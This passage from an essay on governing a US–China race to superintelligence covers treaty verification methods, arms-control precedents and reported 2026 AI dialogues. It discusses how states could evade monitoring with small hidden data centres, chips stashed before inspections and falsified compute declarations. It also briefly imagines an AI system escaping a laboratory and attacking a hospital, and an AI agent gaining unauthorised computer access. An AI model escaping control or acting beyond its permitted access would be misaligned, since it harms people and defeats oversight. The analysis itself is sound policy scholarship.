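Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite public letters and polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, President Biden's executive order on AI, and the creation of government safety institutes. These are good evidence that concern has spread but weaker evidence about *C*, since signing a declaration or opening an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a lead. Governments can also reverse course, as the United States did when President Trump revoked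 Biden's order in January 2025.

### How to tell which game states think they are in

A race between two states does not show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because distrustful states in a trust dilemma also race. The most useful evidence would be how a government responds when it can confirm that its rival has slowed down. It would keep going and try to pull ahead in a prisoner's dilemma, but would slow down too in a trust dilemma. One side could test this by halting a large training run for a month, letting the other side verify the halt, and offering to extend it if the other side did the same.

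A positive response would still leave some doubt, because even in a prisoner's dilemma a government might cooperate for a while to keep its rival from speeding up, then stop when superintelligence was close. Restraint would be more convincing if the government also made it harder for itself to stop cooperating, for example by accepting inspections of its own laboratories or placing its chips where others could monitor them. Demanding inspections only of its rival would give no such reassurance.

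A government's reaction to bad news would also help show how it sees the race. Suppose a serious accident convinces a government that AI is more dangerous than it had thought. If it slows down alone, it probably believes that its own restraint reduces the risk even while its rival races. If it offers to slow down only alongside its rival, it may see the race as a trust dilemma. If it changes nothing, it may still think the prize outweighs the danger, or it may have given up on influencing its rival.

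Private records would be better evidence than speeches. Intelligence assessments might show what officials think a rival would do after a verified pause, and budgets would show whether they are paying for the means to verify one. Analysts would also have to rule out other explanations for a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or money, before treating it as a choice to show restraint.

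## Could a treaty be verified and enforced?

A government willing to hold back if its rival does too still needs to know that the rival has stopped. An agreement to limit AI would have to let each side check that nobody is training models above the agreed size, hiding a large stock of advanced chips, secretly developing better training methods, or using existing models in forbidden ways. MIRI adds that it would help to know what newly trained systems can do.

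Training a model is much easier to police than running it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Inspectors could stop someone from training a dangerous model by watching large data centres, but once it had been trained, they would have to watch almost every small group of chips to stop its use. Deleting the model would not reassure anyone, because the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte and no government can prove that it has kept no copies.

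Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sorted possible agreements by how well states could verify them. They assumed difficult conditions, including rapid progress in training methods and developers who can train a model across many small sites. They found that states could already verify a project in which they pool resources, because members can see how a shared institution uses what they contribute. States could not yet verify compliance with rules about what each other's data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This is an argument for joint development, though members would still have to check each other for secret projects at home.

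*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides the methods into those that need little or no help from the state under suspicion, those that need its permission, and those that need rules about the chips.

| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | New chips that go missing | Production volumes and customers | Possible now, but no international system exists |
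| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres | Sites and their power use | Satellites are; records need the state's help |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips and false declarations | The layout of a site, and perhaps its work | Could start once states agree |
| Devices on chips | What a chip has computed | Little, if the chip has no hidden functions | Some chips have useful features; new ones would take years |
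| Devices beside chips | Data passing between chips | Little, if the encryption works | Needs more research |
| Re-running declared work | False reports about a computation | Code and data, unless a protected site does it | Early research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and research | Research plans | Could start quickly |
| Intelligence gathering | Undeclared sites and intentions | Whatever spies find | Already in use |

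### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could track new AI chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Scher guesses that about three factories produce nearly all the main processors, so inspectors could count what leaves them.

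Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to identify most of the other owners, but about a million chips could still be unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI has identified data centres that hold about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres.

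Whether anyone would notice a hidden data centre depends mainly on its size. The table's last column assumes the computing speed from the earlier estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

| Size of site | Power use | Visible signs | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building this size | About a day |
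| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 11 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | None; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 16 weeks |

A program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government could disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

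Electricity records could help inspectors find data centres, which draw steady power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories, and a government violating the treaty could falsify the records. The world has perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. If a screening method wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 100 to 300 compliant sites to visit.

How hard an agreement is to enforce depends heavily on where it sets the compute limit. Four published proposals set limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about a day to reach the lowest limit and about three years to reach the highest. A higher limit is easier to enforce but permits much more capable models.

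Governments might also hide chips before an agreement takes effect. Scher worries that the United States and China could each set some aside for a secret project once they expected inspectors to arrive. Harack and colleagues suggest that states start tracking chips without waiting for a treaty, which would leave less time to hide them.

### Checking what the chips do

Switching chips off is the easiest measure for inspectors to confirm, but Barnett treats it as a last resort because it would also stop people from running permitted models.

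Scher describes a less costly method of limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange data, while separate groups can answer users' questions with very little communication. Slow connections would obstruct training but not ordinary use. The method would stop working if researchers found efficient ways to train models across scattered sites. Barnett suggests that an agreement could then limit the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, reduce the permitted size of a group, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

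Owners could also declare what their chips have done and let inspectors re-run a random sample. Suppose a developer declares 10,000 pieces of work and falsifies 100 of them. If inspectors re-run 100 pieces, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one false declaration. Re-running 300 raises the chance to about 95%, but if only five declarations are false, it is about 14%. Inspectors also have to allow for small differences in results that can arise when a computer runs the same model twice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines ways to control these differences and to detect hidden functions in chips.

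Re-running work normally requires the owner's code and data, which may be very valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a way to keep them private:

1. As a data centre works, its hardware records a short code for each piece of data. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but changing the data would change the code.
2. The owner later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both states have helped to build and secure.
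3. A program there confirms that the data matches the code, checks it for violations, and releases only the result.

Some leading chips already have features that could record the codes. Adding new ones would take years, and neither side could easily confirm that a finished chip had no hidden functions. Recording devices in the network might take only months to design and install, and states could make them together in older, simpler factories. But Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of using these devices on a large scale are still unclear. The system would also have to withstand attacks by governments, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes.

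None of these methods measures how dangerous a model is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check through physical measurements that other experts can confirm. Methods for examining the inside of an AI system are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments.

### Watching the researchers

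Secret research needs far less equipment than a large training run, but it still needs skilled people. Scher estimates that the top AI companies employ 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that the total is perhaps 100,000 when hardware companies and others are included. Inspectors could interview these people about their work. Auditors could also work inside companies, as American regulators station two inspectors at nuclear power plants.

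Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit many leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. But a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres might also keep them out of its classified research. Even if it had no secret AI project, it could not prove this to its rivals. Whistleblowers might help, though they would need protection from their own governments.

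Interviews would be much less useful if AI systems did most of the research. Inspectors would then need to find out whether anyone was using AI to do research, which Scher considers a much harder problem. Intelligence agencies could look for undeclared sites and check whether declarations were complete, but Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could reliably show everything a rival's data centres compute.

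### What inspections would reveal

In the RAND and Perry World House collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need detailed access to tell them apart. But AI is spreading throughout the economy and the armed forces, so that access could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. States accepted inspections of nuclear power plants because the inspections revealed little about their armed forces.

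This objection is stronger against rules about how states use AI than against limits on training. An inspector checking a training limit does not need to know whether a bank or an army will use the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. If the neutral data centre worked as planned, it would answer much of the objection, but governments would still have to reveal where their chips were, including those at military sites. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment to make later inspections less threatening.

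Vaynman and Volpe would rather have the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel". Its members would make military AI easier to recognise by giving it digital watermarks, separate hardware or isolated networks. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to get advanced military AI from the cartel. Vaynman and Volpe compare this to the history of long-range missiles and space rockets. The superpowers at first deployed both in the same way, but they became easy to tell apart once governments put missiles in underground silos and kept space rockets above ground.

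A cartel could make future limits on weapons easier to verify, but it would do little to prevent a race to superintelligence, because a civilian company could build the dangerous system. Vaynman and Volpe were not trying to prevent such a race; they expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for any to gain a decisive advantage.

### Nuclear, chemical and biological precedents

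Nuclear arms control has worked best when inspectors had something to count or measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The measurement showed whether a missile was legal without revealing how its warheads worked. Harack and colleagues want to verify computation in a similar way.

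The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires states to declare their weapons and open their facilities to inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the convention's controls on chemical ingredients to controls on chips. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but international investigators found that it used sarin again in 2017. Inspectors can confirm declared weapons much more easily than they can find hidden ones. Members may also demand a surprise inspection of another member, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, so there is little evidence of how well this power would work in an AI treaty.

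The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded a huge weapons programme. Western governments learned its scale mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought they would expose secrets without catching cheats. Ordinary laboratories can do much of the forbidden work, so inspectors would have few distinctive sites to look for.

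If a treaty had to limit both training and research on training methods, the limits on training would be much easier to verify. Training uses large data centres, which are more like nuclear plants in how easily they can be monitored, while research on training methods is more like biology, which is harder to monitor.

### How better methods weaken a limit

Scher and colleagues cited a rate at which the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a fixed compute limit permits 243 (3⁵) times as much effective training after five years. If the compute needed falls to a sixth each year, the same limit permits about 7,800 times as much.

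| Yearly fall in compute needed | Effective training allowed after five years | Limit as strict as 10²⁴ FLOP was at the start | Time for one H100 to reach that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 32 times | 3.1 × 10²² FLOP | About a year |
| Threefold | 243 times | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | About seven weeks |
| Sixfold | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About a day and a half |

The actual rate is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it at roughly twofold to sixfold a year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A sixtyfold rate could hardly last for five years, because one H100 could then do in about a second what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead estimated how much models improved each year for a given amount of compute, with results ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its own scale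 of ability.

A treaty might itself slow this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help large models more than small ones. If future innovations were similar, a treaty that kept models small would reduce their benefit. But the evidence is partly extrapolated and covers only the first stage of training. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers.

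Better training methods also make violations easier to hide. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need only 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. A site with 100,000 chips is difficult to conceal, but satellites would probably miss one with 1,000. If efficiency improved sixfold every year, the drop to 1,000 chips would take about two and a half years.

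States could keep the same models banned by lowering the limit every year, as the draft agreement allows. But inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, including the groups of up to 16 H100s that the draft exempts.

They could also restrict research, as the draft would. Cutting the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold would reduce the improvement over five years from 243-fold to about 7.6-fold. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also considers progress in training methods almost impossible to reverse.

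### How long a violator would need

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. An AI treaty would similarly have to keep violators far enough from superintelligence for others to respond in time.

Chips that a state has declared can be as dangerous as chips it has hidden, because the state could openly expel inspectors and seize its own data centres. Other governments might then have very little time to respond. At the speed assumed earlier, a million H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 12 days. The violator might need many such runs and much more research to reach superintelligence, but other governments could not be sure of that.

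A secret violation might take longer, but others would have to discover it first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work as soon as the pause begins, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the time needed to catch up shrinks even though the gap in ability stays the same. A violator that starts after one year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7, which leaves others about half as long to respond.

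Inspectors in the model do not have to be almost certain of catching a violator. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both cooperate, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, and 1 if the two return to racing. At the start, a 32% chance of detection in time makes cheating worth no more than cooperating:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

This may deter a government that weighs its choices carefully, but one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

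As the time to respond shrinks, even basic deterrence becomes more expensive. In Gan's example, the countries stop finding it worthwhile after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, they can cooperate until about month 32, but if it costs twice as much, they never start. These figures depend on invented payoffs and costs, so they can't predict how long a real treaty would last, but they suggest that a long pause, such as the five-year one in Plan A, would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or benefits from cooperation that grew over time.

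The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In Gan's main scenario, the leader would restart as planned and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Losing the lead temporarily would be much less serious if the follower could not use its time ahead to gain lasting power.

### What others could do about it

The draft agreement allows for sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks. Scher suggests adding extra inspections, travel bans and asset freezes. Sanctions have not made North Korea disarm, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. Neither case suggests an easy way to stop the United States or China, particularly if they could finish building superintelligence within months.

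Chip controls would work better against smaller countries. Most could not replace their advanced chips if the few companies that make them stopped selling, though the chips they already had would keep working. The remote switches and shared approvals that Scher and colleagues describe could take effect much faster than sanctions, but a major power would have to agree in advance to have them on its own chips.

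Gan's model relies on a simpler threat, that the other country will resume development too. A great power could carry this out alone, without a court or a military attack. But restarting has to be worth the extra danger, so the fear of catastrophe that makes a government want a treaty could also weaken its threat to abandon one. If a government came to fear a catastrophe much more than a rival's dominance, it might keep its own programme paused even after it caught the rival cheating. A rival that knew this would have less reason to comply.

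As under MAIM, governments would have to weigh the risks of a false alarm against those of responding too late, and the right balance would change over the course of a pause. In Gan's example, discovering a violation ten months after it begins is soon enough if it begins on the first day of the pause, but too late if it begins a year in.

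## What the United States and China appear to want

No treaty on superintelligence could work without the United States and China. Both governments want to lead in AI, but a country can compete over chips, exports and the use of AI in factories without accepting less safety to win a race to superintelligence. The Trump administration has made these two kinds of competition harder to tell apart by calling all AI "super intelligence", or SI. An American official who talks about winning in SI may only mean selling more chips and software than China.

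### Is China racing?

*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that the story of two countries racing to superintelligence comes mostly from people and organisations associated with the United States. Some of the people who tell this story benefit from it. A company can point to China when it wants lighter regulation at home or tighter controls on its foreign competitors. The story could still be true, since American analysts could have been the first to notice a real race, but claims about China's intentions need evidence from China.

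The Chinese government wants to be a leading technological power. AI is central to its latest five-year plan, which aims to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", as the political scientist Erica Lonergan notes in War on the Rocks (2026). But a country could do that by having the best factories, robots and chips, without building superintelligence. The government's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set more specific targets, including adoption rates for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China could also meet those targets without building anything close to superintelligence.

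Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the final goal. He described three stages: AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud computing over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. The roadmap shows that Americans are not the only ones trying to build superintelligence, though it also helps Alibaba sell cloud services and doesn't show whether the company would neglect safety to get there first. The Chinese government could stop Alibaba and has not, but tolerating a company's project takes much less commitment than running a national one.

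Xi Jinping has spoken more directly about AI's dangers than Trump has. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and a month later he said countries must work together to keep it under human control, according to CBS News. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, has written that the danger of human extinction is growing by the day. If Chinese leaders share even part of that fear, they have a reason to want restraint on both sides. But Lonergan points out that China also judges AI's risks by how they affect the security of the regime and the party. "Human control" might therefore mean the party's control, and the government could sincerely want that while developing AI as fast as possible.

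China's chip purchases are another clue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could legally get, because China was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that thought superintelligence was close and decisive would probably want every powerful chip it could buy, so turning them down suggests that China cares more about not depending on American suppliers than about speed. However, Bessent was defending his own government's policy, and Chinese companies still want the computing power, since they have rented advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

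The public evidence shows that China's government wants to use AI widely and make its own technology, and that Chinese companies want to go further. It doesn't show a state project to reach superintelligence first. Such a project might be secret, but it would need a large share of China's limited supply of advanced chips, so the companies would probably notice the shortage.

### Is the United States racing?

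Trump talks about AI much more as a race. In September 2026 he dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He repeated the slogan in November with his new term in it, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The slogan sounds like a belief in decisive strategic advantage, but it doesn't specify what the winner would get. In his administration's AI Action Plan, winning had much to do with markets and technical standards.

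Trump's decisions fit the commercial meaning better. A president who thought a few months' lead would decide which country dominated the world would be unlikely to sell China H200 chips, or to suggest selling it the more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump made this suggestion in the same week that his Commerce Department tightened export controls. The department had begun to require licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, so that Chinese companies could not use them there. Trump had postponed even tougher limits because he did not want to "insult China" before visiting it.

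Disagreement within the administration explains some of this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent wanted a harder line. Trump acknowledged both views, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He said he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept its getting none, but that China would then make its own. The resulting policy may not reflect anyone's settled view of superintelligence.

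The United States could be racing even without a government plan to build superintelligence. Its leading companies are openly trying to build it, and some politicians oppose quick regulation for fear of losing to China. A government that lets its companies take risks for this reason is accepting less safety to gain speed, whatever its president thinks superintelligence is. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that American officials do consider AI risky but put competition first when they think about China. The public evidence that the United States is racing is stronger than the evidence that China is.

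### The two accounts of the September summit

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The White House did not confirm the plan at the time. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York, where the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security.

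Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the visit in a fact sheet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the fact sheet. China published its account through its foreign ministry and state media, including Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
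|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits, and jointly preventing misuse and abuse |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A channel for communicating about SI incidents | A channel for communicating about AI-related incidents |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | China respects the American choice of term |

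Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China did not confirm this, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*, and its officials continued to refer to "artificial intelligence". The dialogue's name is therefore no evidence that either government had agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense. The Chinese account also included the principle that AI must stay under human control. This resembles a 2024 agreement between the two countries that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

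The two governments also had different purposes. A Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an important pathway for the world and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Trump told other leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". China may hope to build wider rules on the dialogue, while Trump may want it partly because it keeps decisions about AI between the two governments. They can start talking without settling this difference, but would have to settle it before writing a treaty that other countries would join.

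Neither account included any limit on what anyone could build. There was no enforcement or verification, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

### What a hotline can do

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures and should be judged as such. Arms control limits weapons and usually includes ways to verify and enforce the limits. Confidence-building measures leave each side's forces as they are and aim only to prevent a war that neither side wants, such as one started by an accident or a misunderstanding.

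The United States and the Soviet Union developed ways to manage crises after the Cuban missile crisis. They set up a hotline in 1963, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculations. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement on incidents between their navies. In 1987 they agreed to create centres for reducing nuclear risks, which began handling cyber crises too in 2013. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

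This record shows that rivals can keep such arrangements going through long periods of hostility, but also that a country can easily stop taking part. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Lonergan adds that governments may come to treat the talks as an achievement in themselves and lose sight of their purpose. She still thinks the measures can be useful when a country abandons them, because a sudden departure from agreed behaviour can give others early warning.

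Lonergan thinks arms control for AI is much less likely at present. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the great powers have shown little interest in replacing it. They are even less likely to accept limits on a technology whose military value they can't yet judge. But neither the United States nor China wants an accidental war caused by AI. Lonergan cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises.

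An incident channel could be useful if an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital. Without a message from Washington, Chinese officials would have to guess whether the attack was deliberate. Their trust in a message calling it an accident would depend on whether the United States would also send one after a deliberate attack. Suppose they initially think there is a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate, and that the United States would always report an accident but would also claim one after half of its deliberate attacks. The message would then lower their estimate to about 11%. If they think the United States would always claim an accident, the message would not change their estimate, and they would need evidence that is hard to fake, such as technical records of what the system did.

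Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing the reports on. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who also spoke to VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm.

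A channel like this would do little to slow a race directly, because a government could report every accident and still develop AI as fast as possible. It might help indirectly, because reports of real failures could bring the two governments' views of the danger closer together, as could joint research on the risks. But the reports would also reveal something about how advanced each side's systems were, which is one reason both might withhold them.

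### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange due by the end of the month. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention one. In that account, Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

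Bessent announced the main result on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. Bessent's description also varied, from "any military decisions" at one point to only major military operations at another. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

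If both countries kept to it, the understanding would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, and could make an accidental war less likely. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, so a company could build superintelligence without breaking it. It may also be hard to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. A commander under pressure to decide that quickly might approve whatever the AI recommended, which would still formally count as human involvement.

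On 20 November, Trump made a broader announcement that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because super intelligence might be "too super". This was a significant change, since he had argued that regulation would help China. He gave no details or dates, and he was under pressure at the time over technology outages in the United States. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips that had allegedly reached China. She thought Chinese officials could see the Americans fighting among themselves and did not know whom to talk to.

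### Pressure at home

Part of the American shift may come from people outside the government. After Amodei's essay in September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also let outside evaluators work inside the company, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Laboratory employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in their own names. Their concern deserves attention because they may know about systems that the public has not seen, but they can't commit their employers to anything.

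On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It shows that his administration accepts some safety measures if the companies agree to them. It would not reassure China much, because Washington cannot use it to make a company keep its promises.

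Opinion polls suggest that many Americans would go further, though the answers depend on the question. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. When a Gallup survey the same year asked people to choose between two policies, about 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Neither result shows how people would answer if they thought China would keep developing AI as fast as it could.

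In the midterm elections of 3 November, people in both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres, according to WGCU. They often complained about noise and pollution, so the results are weak evidence of concern about superintelligence. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. One Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

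The same Congress could also make an agreement with China harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects relations to become more hostile once that Congress meets in January. Members who want stricter rules for American companies may also want stricter controls on China, such as a proposed law to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. One analyst told CNA that Beijing would probably treat that law as a red line. Trump needs Congress to pass any law binding American companies, but its members may distrust his dealings with Xi.

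### How much their actions reveal

Neither government has yet given up much to show that it wants restraint. The September agreement did not require either country to delay a training run or admit an inspector, and neither government offered a halt at either summit that the other could verify. Their behaviour so far does not show whether they would slow down together if they trusted each other or only want to calm relations while they compete.

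There is better evidence that both countries want to avoid an accidental war. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents was moving slowly because American officials disagreed about it. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said in December that the United States wanted strategic stability and was not trying to strangle China, but he still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

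Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade quoted by the Global Times, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage AI's risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Bessent has said almost the same thing. China rejects the idea that the United States should keep its advantage, but it can cooperate on risks without agreeing to stay behind. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told CBS News that proposing a coordinated slowdown might be the wrong way to approach the Chinese government. She suggested starting with cybersecurity, misuse by terrorists and technical talks between lower-level officials.

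Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that each country reduce the risks of AI for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. This would provide better evidence of what each government wants than summits do, though it would not stop a race. If either government passed a law that made its AI companies report dangerous incidents or delay unsafe systems, it would be making a real sacrifice that the other could see.
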